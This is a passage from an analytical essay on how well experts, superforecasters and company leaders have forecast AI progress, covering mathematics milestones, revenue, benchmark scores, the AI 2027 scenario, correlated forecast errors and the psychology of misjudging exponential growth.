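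In 2023 the respondents gave 33 of 39 tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. The other six were replicating a machine-learning paper, writing a new one, proving theorems that top journals would publish, solving a famous open problem in mathematics, working out the physical laws of a simulated world, and wiring a house. Five of these are research tasks, and AI advanced much faster in mathematical research than the respondents expected.

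### Unsolved problems in mathematics

In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for the solution of each of these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey. The survey had 1,580 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and Todd gives their median answer as about 2054.

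In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November. That Millennium problem concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The median was therefore about 28 years too late on a forecast of only 30 years.

The wording leaves some room for dispute, but 2054 is a poor estimate on any plausible reading. In the 2023 survey, the AI system was given a list of problems to choose from and had to solve one without further human input, so a strict judge might not count a proof that people helped to produce. However, the list could also include famous problems outside the Millennium set, and Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October 2026.

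Part of the error came from inconsistent answers. In 2023, respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task before they could solve an open problem, even though solving an open problem is one of those tasks.

Groups that followed AI forecasting more closely also underestimated progress, though by less. Murphy and colleagues report that the median LEAP expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, which is 4% a year if spread evenly over the 15 years. Sarma and colleagues report that the top quarter of experts gave 81% or more and the bottom quarter gave 30% or less. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median date among 17 forecasters was December 2035, with about a one-in-four chance of a solution before 2030. The Metaculus question is stricter because it requires the AI system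 to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so the 2026 results may not settle it for some time.

Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. He had expected FrontierMath scores to rise more slowly and thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Many forecasters assumed such a gap for AI in general, but in mathematics it turned out to be small.

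LEAP panelists who gave high probabilities often cited a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. Panelists who gave low probabilities mostly ignored such statements or dismissed them as publicity. A rival company solved one first, about two months after the period Hassabis gave had ended, but the panelists who took his statement seriously still made better forecasts.

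### Revenue, use and public concern

The record on economic effects is shorter, and many of the forecasts come from the AI Digest survey. Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, recall that when the survey opened in November 2024, people were debating whether AI progress had stalled. Annualized revenue in the table is current revenue scaled up to a full year.

| Quantity | Forecasters | Forecast | Result |
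|---|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters Todd compared | 4% | 5.7% |
| Share of Americans who call computers or advancing technology the country's most important problem, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 2% | About 0.6% |

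The AI Digest respondents underestimated revenue by almost half, even though most of them expected fast progress in AI. Epoch AI checked whether this was because they had forecast total revenue for the year, which would be lower than the annualized figure in December. Of the 33 people who explained their revenue forecasts, only two had clearly forecast total revenue, while nine referred to annualized revenue.

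An outdated starting figure caused more of the error. The survey form listed current revenue as $4.7 billion, OpenAI's figure from August 2024, but the three companies' total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the listed figure. Applying the same growth to $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, which closes roughly half of the proportional gap between the forecast and the result. The other half arose because revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8, while many respondents extrapolated a doubling or tripling each year.

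Most people's forecasts for 2026 were again too slow. Revenue passed the superforecasters' year-end figure five months early. Todd predicted that the leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026. He thinks this may prove too high, but it was the only one of his forecasts that erred in that direction.

Public concern is the clearest case of an economic or social forecast that overestimated the speed of change. About 0.4% of Americans named technology as the top problem in 2024. Respondents expected that share to grow roughly fivefold, and some predicted more than 5%, because they thought job losses and worries about AI safety would make it a leading political issue. The measure is crude because the difference between 0.4% and 0.6% in a poll of 1,000 is only two people, and because someone can be very worried about AI and still consider another problem more important.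 Epoch AI also suspects that many respondents chose a round number.

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on employment or gross domestic product (GDP) by 2026, and Todd considers them right so far. Their error on revenue is compatible with this, because the US economy produces about $30 trillion a year and $100 billion of revenue is about 0.3% of that. Forecasters could have been wrong about AI companies' sales by a factor of two without a noticeable difference in GDP.

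The next few years will be a harder test of forecasts. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults and employees of Anthropic. More than half of the employees, but only 5% of US workers, thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least four fifths of their current work. Both groups could be right, because they do different jobs. They disagree directly about scientific discovery, since 91% of the employees but only 39% of US adults expect that AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. In both groups, people who thought AI would take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

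### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and far surpass people by the end of 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a member of the team, suggests treating it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, considered 2027 the most likely year, but his median was 2028, and other members had later medians. Progress somewhat slower than the scenario would therefore not prove their forecasts too fast.

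AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the AI 2027 scenario with events up to early 2026. For each quantitative prediction, the team estimated how fast events were moving relative to the scenario, where 1 means on pace and 0.5 means half as fast. Averaging over individual predictions gave 0.75, but 7 of the 15 concerned computing power. To keep that subject from dominating, the team also averaged over categories, which gave about 0.65.

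AI 2027 was more accurate in some categories than in others. It predicted that OpenAI's annualized revenue would reach $18 billion, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. The score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The forecasters also concluded that AI was speeding up AI research less than they had thought, mainly because they had overestimated the speedup at the start of the scenario. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace when compared with the forecasters' model, or 0.66 times when compared with the graph they originally published, which contained an error.

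In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the overall estimate to between 0.7 and 0.9 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Part of the increase came from dropping older predictions from the calculation rather than from faster progress. These included predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025, where progress had been slower than predicted. Their largest error was again on public concern about AI, which had not risen in the survey they used. The scenario's revenue forecast had become much too low. According to Todd, it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

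By November the team thought AI progress was ahead of the scenario on its most important measure. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put the speedup five months ahead of the scenario. In August their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November. METR's estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by overall progress anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Even so, critics who in early 2026 had called AI 2027 much too fast had a far weaker case by the end of the year.

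### Company leaders

Company leaders have more often predicted milestones too early. In spring 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any individual human by the end of 2025. In January 2025 OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. In March 2025 Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks all three as missed.

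Altman's forecast is the least clear of the three, because whether AI agents had joined the workforce depends on how many workers have to use them, and in what jobs. The AI Futures Project found that agents for everyday computer tasks struggled to attract users in 2025, but programming agents spread quickly. By September, one of them, Anthropic's Claude Code, was earning more than $500 million a year.

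AI Forecast Ledger also grades a well-known prediction from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer then working part-time at Google, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The website counts this as wrong because the number of US radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. But Hinton's prediction was about how well AI would read scans, and a hospital may need just as many radiologists after AI becomes better at that part of their work.

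Five of the 11 predictions on the website have been settled, and only one of those came true, a bet by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would win an olympiad gold medal by 2025. These results don't fairly measure how often AI company leaders are right, because the site deliberately selects the most attention-grabbing predictions and includes some by Hinton and Yudkowsky, who did not run AI companies.

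Todd's comparison is more favorable to company leaders. He found that they had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months, and that someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Most LEAP forecasts implied much slower progress than company leaders described. A leader who is a year too early has made a smaller error than a researcher who is 28 years too late, but leaders have also made claims too vague to score.

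### Do forecasters overrate practical effects?

One popular explanation for the mixed record is that forecasters underestimate how fast AI improves on tests and overestimate how fast it becomes useful. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, argues that models become more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect very advanced AI soon, but more useful at the rate predicted by people who expect it later.

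Several forecasts of AI's effects were too high. Forecasters expected public concern to rise more than it did, OpenAI's valuation grew more slowly than AI 2027 projected, and hospitals kept hiring radiologists. Forecasts of economic indicators in the Metaculus tournament were also slightly too high, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The AI Digest respondents, the superforecasters and the AI 2027 team all underestimated AI revenue, and the first group did so while overestimating the SWE-bench Verified score. The share of work done with AI's help was also higher than most forecasters expected. Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, because it can rise when investors' enthusiasm lets start-ups spend freely on AI services. Still, it is hard to argue that people overestimated AI's practical effects when their revenue forecasts were too low by a factor of two.

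AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its models during 2025. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping to make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. If the three increases were independent, these probabilities would imply a 12% chance of that, so the result is only weak evidence that respondents expected too little progress. Their reasoning about weapons is stronger evidence. Many argued that it would be hard for AI to invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right, but they also didn't expect AI to give meaningful help to people with only basic training. Such help was enough for the higher rating, and GPT-5.2 seems to have provided it.

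A narrower version of the explanation fits these cases better. Forecasters underestimated what customers would quickly do themselves, such as buying a subscription or using AI at work. They were more often too early in predicting changes that need many other people to act, such as a shift in public opinion or a hospital's decision to employ fewer doctors. With only a handful of cases, though, it is easy to find a distinction that fits after the results are known.

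Epoch AI suggests that forecasters do worse on practical effects partly because there is less good data to extrapolate from. This may explain the error on public concern. It is less convincing for revenue, because respondents had recent figures and a clear trend. Those who expected revenue to triple would have been more than $11 billion too low even if they had started from the correct figure.

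## Whether chance or selection could explain the pattern

Dozens of forecasts of AI progress have been too slow, but they amount to far fewer independent tests because many of them depended on the same few advances. People also choose which benchmarks to forecast and which misses to write about, and some of the scores are unreliable.

### Questions with a shared cause

In late 2024 AI companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability and difficulty. Every model that set a new high on that scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and a trend line fitted in September 2024 would have been slightly too low for the following year. A forecaster who didn't foresee reasoning models could therefore have underestimated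 scores in mathematics, programming and science for the same reason, and those three misses would be largely one mistake.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that each of n forecast errors has variance σ² and that every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then (σ²/n)[1 + (n − 1)ρ], as *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) explains for correlated ratings. Independent errors would average out faster. To find how many of them would give the same variance, we set this expression equal to σ²/n_eff, which gives

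n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about three independent ones (20/6.7). Adding questions hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, or about 3.3 here. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives this limit for repeated samples from AI models.

| Correlation between errors | 4 questions | 20 questions | 100 questions |
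|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The coin-toss test for bias is much weaker when forecast errors are correlated. If a common factor gives the signs of the errors a correlation of 0.3, the chance that at least 15 of 20 outcomes land above their forecast medians rises from about 2% to about 25%.

The right value of ρ for AI forecasts is uncertain. The closest published figures are correlations between benchmark scores, not forecast errors. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different subjects. These figures are probably too high for our purpose, because they partly reflect the fact that models released years apart rank the same way on almost any test, which forecasters already knew. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and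 Fall of G in AGI*, compared models released closer together and found that the average correlation between four benchmarks fell from 0.90 in 2023 and early 2024 to 0.43 after reasoning models arrived, though the second figure comes from only four models. The AI Digest respondents' errors for 2025 went in both directions, which also suggests a moderate correlation. So 0.3 is a reasonable guess. *AI benchmarking has a Y axis problem* gives a similar estimate, that 20 benchmarks showing the same trend might be worth about three data points.

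Metaculus' *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* proposes a rule of thumb that gives each question in a group of N related questions a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1). The XPT's four AI questions would then count as about 1.9 questions in total. This weighting reduces the factor by which those questions favored the specialists over the superforecasters from 65 to about 7. The rule is only a rough guide here because Metaculus designed it for logically connected questions, such as whether a quantity will exceed 1 and whether it will exceed 2.

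Shared causes do less to explain misses in successive periods. Forecasters can adjust after a surprise, so an unbiased forecaster's next error should be equally likely to go either way. Hypermind's forecasters were too low on MMLU for June 2022 and again for June 2023, after seeing the first result. But Metaculus forecasters were about right for 2023, and the 2025 errors were mixed. If we count periods instead of questions, the record is short and uneven.

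Correlation between questions also doesn't make an extreme result on a single question less extreme. The 2022 results on MATH and MMLU were both above Hypermind's 90% intervals, so even if we treat the two as one event, the forecasters had given it a probability of about 5% at most. That probability was low partly because the software limited how wide forecasts could be. In a comment on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), Lifland estimated about a 40% chance that his own interval would have included the MMLU result if the software had allowed wider forecasts.

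### Which benchmarks people forecast

A benchmark near its maximum leaves little to forecast, so people mostly ask for forecasts on new benchmarks where AI still does badly. Some benchmark developers make sure that the starting score is low. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) describes recent benchmarks whose creators tested candidate questions on a panel of models and dropped those that enough of the models answered correctly. The panel will have missed some of the remaining questions through bad luck or some peculiar weakness. The next model may do better on those questions without being more capable overall, and a forecast extrapolated from the starting score will then be too low.

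Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them so far. Scores can also rise very quickly at first. A reader of Steinhardt's post gave the example of LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the best score rose from 7.3% in the paper that introduced it to 49% within a year. The speed depends partly on how many questions a benchmark has at each level of difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) shows that a model's score may barely change as it improves if the benchmark has few questions at its level. By the same reasoning, a small improvement can raise the score a lot if many questions are about equally hard.

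Companies then work to raise their scores on the benchmarks that become well known. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Anthropic often put SWE-bench Verified first when it announced a model, and some people's job was to improve scores on it. Krakauer points out that human intelligence tests have no such feedback loop.

Forecasters were predicting scores and could have allowed for companies' efforts to raise them, so those efforts don't excuse the errors. But they do limit what we can infer from the errors, since someone can underestimate a benchmark score without underestimating AI's general ability. Targeted training also doesn't explain some of the misses well. *AI forecasting two years in* explains that the MMLU score Hypermind's forecasters badly underestimated in 2023 came from GPT-4 without any fine-tuning for the test. In 2025, forecasters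 overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified even though companies were working to raise them.

Organizers can prevent one kind of selection by writing the questions in advance. Steinhardt chose four benchmarks in 2021, so forecasters' errors on MATH couldn't have been his reason for picking it. He also included the altered pictures, on which progress was slower than forecast. But his own research group had created MATH, and scores on it were then very low, so his contest was more likely than a random choice of benchmarks to include one with room for a sudden rise.

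### Which misses people hear about

Hypermind's 2022 miss on MATH is more interesting to retell than a forecast that was nearly right. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states that AI capabilities have "consistently surprised experts for over a decade". Its evidence includes the 2022 and 2023 results of Steinhardt's contests and the sudden jump on FrontierMath in late 2024. But Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd forecast the 2023 scores well, and many people expected too much after the FrontierMath jump.

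The choice of starting date can have the same effect. Ho and colleagues say they started their test forecast in September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared, because a trend line would look worst from there. Metaculus recommends choosing the scoring method before the results are in, since afterward people can usually find one that supports the conclusion they prefer.

Forecasts that haven't reached their deadline pose a less obvious problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. By 2025 the answer could be known only if it was no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. The reverse is true of a question about whether AI will reach a milestone by 2030, which can be answered yes at any time but can't be answered no until 2030 is over. Similarly, because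 record scores never fall, a forecast of the 2030 record can prove too low in 2026 but can't yet prove too high.

Selection affects several of the most dramatic misses, including the LEAP experts' benchmark forecasts for 2030 and AI researchers' 2054 date for a famous mathematical problem, because any similar forecasts that were too optimistic won't be proved wrong for years. The XPT's olympiad question has the same problem, since it asked for the year of the first gold medal and only a win could settle it early. The XPT's three benchmark questions avoid this problem because they asked for scores in 2024 and would have been settled that year whatever happened.

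The most reliable evidence comes from question sets whose deadlines have passed and whose results have been published in full. The Metaculus tournament nearly meets this standard, because Prieto analyzed every question that had clearly resolved, including those on which forecasters expected too much. He didn't think the biggest misses were close calls, and none of them seemed to depend, as the 2022 MATH result did, on a paper that came out just before the deadline. The cases in which forecasters expected too much may be weak evidence about AI. In a later exchange with a Metaculus employee, Prieto explained that the worst misses on computing power came from a temporary rise in the price of graphics chips, probably caused by supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners.

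### Faults in the scores

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the kind of public evidence used to forecast AI progress, up to August 12, 2026. The audit covered 62 AI systems and 144 events, such as model releases, test results and corrections. Of the 71 events with substantial measurements, 52 (73%) came from METR's time-horizon tests. The 16 sources provided only about as much variety as two equal sources would have (the squares of their shares of the measurements sum to 0.542, and the reciprocal is 1.85). A flaw in METR's tasks could therefore distort most of the measurements at once. Costa selected these systems to study how capability depends on computing power, so the percentages don't describe AI testing in general. Even for that purpose the data were limited, because only seven of the 62 systems had both a METR 50% time horizon and an estimate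 of the computing power used to train them.

Changes to a test can make a good forecast look bad. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured with both an older and a newer version of its tests. Each doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to an increase of about 2.3 times on the new one. A correct forecast of an eightfold increase on the old version would therefore look too slow on the new one, where the increase would be about 12 times. Because the comparison covers only seven systems, the increase on the new version could be anywhere from about 8 to 18 times.

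Differences between testers can also hide an error. The AI Digest survey listed about 24%, OpenAI's own figure for o3, as the starting score on FrontierMath. The result at the end of 2025 came from Epoch AI, whose best score for o3 was 18.7%. A person who saw the 24% and predicted 40% expected a rise of 16 points. Epoch AI measured a rise of 22 points, so that forecast was almost exactly right about the score but modestly underestimated progress.

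The rules on MATH had a similar effect. The research behind the winning score in 2023 also included a technique that added about 10 points, but the technique used training data that the rules excluded, so Steinhardt couldn't count the higher score. Under looser rules, his forecast would have looked less accurate and Hypermind's 2021 forecast even worse.

*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) warns that public test questions often end up in AI models' training data, so models can memorize the answers. This contamination raises scores and makes forecasts look too slow, while wrong answer keys lower the highest possible score and make forecasts look too fast. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found documented problems of these and other kinds in 40 of 60 benchmarks. Those 40 were more saturated than the rest, but they were also almost two years older on average, and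 a benchmark's age and number of questions were the best predictors of saturation. Keeping the test questions private made no reliable difference to saturation, which suggests that leaked answers are not the main reason scores approach the maximum.

A fault of five or ten points could reverse the direction of the error on FrontierMath or SWE-bench Verified, where the forecasts were close to the results, but it couldn't account for the 37.6-point error on MATH in 2022.

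### Past errors and permanent bias

The claim that best survives these objections is that most benchmark forecasts made in 2021 and 2022 underestimated how quickly language models would improve. Hypermind and the XPT used different forecasters and questions, the organizers wrote the questions in advance, and the largest errors were far bigger than the known faults in the scores. The exceptions are Steinhardt's and Metaculus's forecasts from July 2022, made after Minerva's result. In 2023, Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks up to that point.

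It is much harder to show that people have a permanent tendency to underestimate AI. The forecasts from 2019 and 2020 had no clear bias, and the AI Digest forecasts for 2025 were fairly close. Prieto expected forecasters to learn from their earlier errors, and said that he had done so himself. The September 2024 trend line, which was slightly low, also shows that a simple formula can produce forecasts that are too low without any human prejudice about AI.

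Progress may have accelerated. Ho and colleagues estimate that the capability of the best models rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 units a year afterward. Their method isn't very reliable, because it detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. But if the pace did nearly double, people who had correctly measured the earlier trend would still have forecast too little progress.

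The most recent forecasts are harder to explain this way. By spring 2026, LEAP's panelists had several years of surprises to learn from, yet before the survey closed, a new measurement had nearly reached the experts' year-end forecast for the 80% time horizon.

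## The rate of progress forecasters assume

Any numerical forecast combines a starting level with an assumed rate of change. Forecasters can usually look up the starting level, so they disagree mainly about the rate. Some assume no change, or the pace of earlier technologies. Others extend recent gains in a straight line, fit a curve to them, or expect the fastest recent pace to continue. At the start of 2026, the best AI system had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, and these assumptions gave year-end forecasts from five to 54 hours.

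### Base rates

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something has happened in comparable past cases. If leaders in a group of similar countries have lost power in about one year out of ten, a forecaster can start at 10% for any one of them next year and then adjust for the news. This works well in geopolitics because next year usually resembles earlier years in relevant ways, and because most questions cover a few months, when most governments, borders and alliances don't change. Superforecasters earned their records mostly on such questions.

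AI systems usually get closer to a milestone each year. A system that fails a test this year will probably fail it by less than last year's system did, whereas a country does not get closer to a coup with each year it goes without one. A common rule for estimating the chance that something will happen for the first time next year is to divide one by the number of years without it plus two. If no AI system has passed a test in ten years of trying, the rule gives a chance of one in twelve, regardless of how narrowly the latest system failed.

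The rule also treats the ten years as equal attempts. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, cites an estimate that the computing power behind AI models has historically grown three to four times a year. At 3.5 times a year, next year's computing power is 2.5 times the total for all previous years. The rule may still be reasonable if no one knows how much computing power the test requires, even to within a factor of a thousand, because each year adds about the same number of doublings. It fails when scores are already climbing or growth is speeding up.

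Comparing FrontierMath with other leading benchmarks, which often saturate within two years of release, would have helped. The LEAP experts' median forecast was that FrontierMath would score only 75% in 2030, six years after its release. Assuming no change would have been even less accurate here, although individual forecasters failed to beat that rule across the whole XPT.

### Experiments on exponential growth

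People may also choose low rates because they misjudge exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every period. In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to extend such series by intuition. Two years later Timmers and Wagenaar summarized the result in a formula in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*. If the true series is y = e^(bx), each step multiplies the last value by e^b, but people extend the series as if each step multiplied it by αe^(βb). An accurate forecaster would have α = 1 and β = 1. For most people β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph.

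Timmers and Wagenaar give the example of an index that runs 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 in the years 1971 to 1975. If the exponential growth continues, the index will reach 22,026 in 1980. A forecaster who starts from the 1975 value and assumes a fifth of the true exponential growth rate (α = 1, β = 0.20) would predict about 400. Even a straight line through the last two numbers gives a higher prediction, 613.

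The error shrinks when the numbers fall instead of rising. Timmers and Wagenaar showed falling series to 35 students in Utrecht and asked some of them for a later value. The median student's β was between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter were accurate. Extra data made predictions worse. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 psychology students the same stretch of growth as three, five or seven numbers. Students who saw three numbers gave predictions about three times as high as students who saw seven. They were no more sensitive to the growth rate, since β was close to zero in every group, but the wide gaps between the numbers made them more willing to write down a large one. If this carries over to AI, people who follow every new model may be worse at predicting overall growth than people who look once a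 year.

Researchers found the same bias during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days in March 2020. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated growth that had already happened, by 45.7% on average. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* found that knowing about the bias does not prevent it. When the question was about case numbers, more than 80% of participants expected other people to guess too low, and participants then guessed too low themselves.

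Describing growth in doubling times reduced the bias in that experiment. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021) found that estimates were also much more accurate when the graph had a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal ratios. METR describes its trend in doubling times and fits it on a logarithmic scale, so people who follow its work already see the data in these more helpful forms.

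Psychologists disagree about the cause of the error. In *Perception of inflation*, Jones (1984) argued that people extend the numbers with a polynomial, such as a quadratic, rather than an exponential with too small an exponent. The 1978 experiment counts against this, because the simplest polynomial through seven of the numbers climbs much faster than the simplest one through three, yet the students predicted slower growth from seven numbers than from three. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people and found that they extended straight lines precisely and with little bias, so curvature seems to be the difficulty. In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) argues that one seminal and still widely cited study is seriously flawed. The bias has appeared in enough separate experiments that it probably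 doesn't depend on any one of them, but the exact values of β from the 1970s deserve less trust.

These findings may not carry over to experienced forecasters. The students in the 1970s had 20 or 30 seconds for each problem and were told to assume that the growth would continue. A LEAP panelist can use a spreadsheet and doesn't know whether the trend will last. Expecting exponential growth to slow is often sensible, because in practice most of it eventually levels off.

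### Points, ratios and odds

Forecasters who use a spreadsheet still have to decide what to assume stays constant. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rose from 10% to 20% over the past year.

| What stays constant | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The yearly gain in points | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| The yearly gain on the logit scale | 36% | 56% | 74% |
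| The yearly ratio | 40% | 80% | 160%, which is impossible |

The logit of a score p is the logarithm of the odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)). An S-shaped rise from 0% to 100% becomes a straight line on this scale. If a score rises from 10% to 20% in a year, the odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. Three more years at that rate bring the odds to 0.25 × 2.25³, or about 2.85, which corresponds to a score of 74%. Adding 10 points a year instead gives a score of 50%, which is 24 points lower.

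Todd made a mistake of this kind in early 2025 by not fully appreciating that, when progress is steady on a log scale, a jump from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%. At such low scores, the two jumps are also nearly equal on a logit scale, since the odds grow by factors of 2.04 and 2.25. The comparison doesn't work at higher scores, because a score of 60% can't double.

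### When an S-curve fit fails

The 74% in the table depends on the assumption that scores can reach 100%. If faulty questions kept every system below 60%, the same two years of data would imply a score of only 53% three years later. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey seem to have ignored such ceilings. Epoch AI estimates that the highest possible average score on RE-Bench is 1.82, and a few of them forecast more than that. The models that Epoch AI has run on SWE-bench Verified have together solved 87% of the problems, so the median forecast of 88% required one system to do about as well as all of them combined.

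With time horizons, no one knows the ceiling or the midpoint, where an S-curve is steepest. An S-curve with ceiling C, growth rate k and midpoint m has the formula

h(t) = C / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Long before its midpoint, a logistic curve with ceiling C, growth rate k and midpoint m is almost the exponential Ce^(k(t − m)). If we raise the ceiling tenfold and move the midpoint later by ln(10)/k, the early part of the curve stays nearly the same. For a quantity that doubles every seven months, that delay is about 23 months. Early data therefore looks nearly the same whether growth will stop at 10 hours or at 100 hours about two years later. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), calls the timing of any plateau "essentially impossible to predict" while there is no sign of leveling off.

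Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 record-setting models, the latest from November 2025, and put the midpoint at June 6, 2025. An S-curve levels off at twice its midpoint height. GPT-5 came out two months after the midpoint with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve implied a limit of roughly four and a half hours at most. By mid-January, before the paper appeared, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March. The 95% interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, so even its low end is well above the limit the curve implied.

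The S-curve had fitted the past much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. But Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimizing errors in the horizons themselves, whereas METR minimized errors in the horizons' logarithms, so the few longest horizons counted most in the S-curve's fit. The S-curve also has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast.

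They also built a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for the abilities of the underlying language model and one for reasoning. It matched METR's trend until about July 2026 and then leveled off. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, which is evidence against a plateau around July. The argument behind the model is harder to dismiss. If each new technique follows its own S-curve, exponential growth lasts only as long as new techniques keep arriving, and past data can't show whether they will.

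### Which years to extrapolate from

Forecasters who agree on exponential growth still have to choose which years to measure it over. If a five-hour horizon doubles every d months, it will be 5 × 2^(12/d) hours after a year.

| Data behind the trend | Doubling time | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original estimate, from 2019 on | 7 months | 16 hours |
| 2019 to 2025, revised tests | 196 days | 18 hours |
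| Since 2023, revised tests | 131 days | 34 hours |
| Models from 2024 and 2025 | About 3.5 months | 54 hours |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the two figures in days, which come from METR, and the 3.5 months comes from *METR Time Horizons*. An estimate from a shorter period reflects a change of pace sooner but is less certain because it uses fewer models. The 95% interval for the post-2023 doubling time is 107 to 161 days, and that range alone puts the projected time horizon between 24 and 53 hours.

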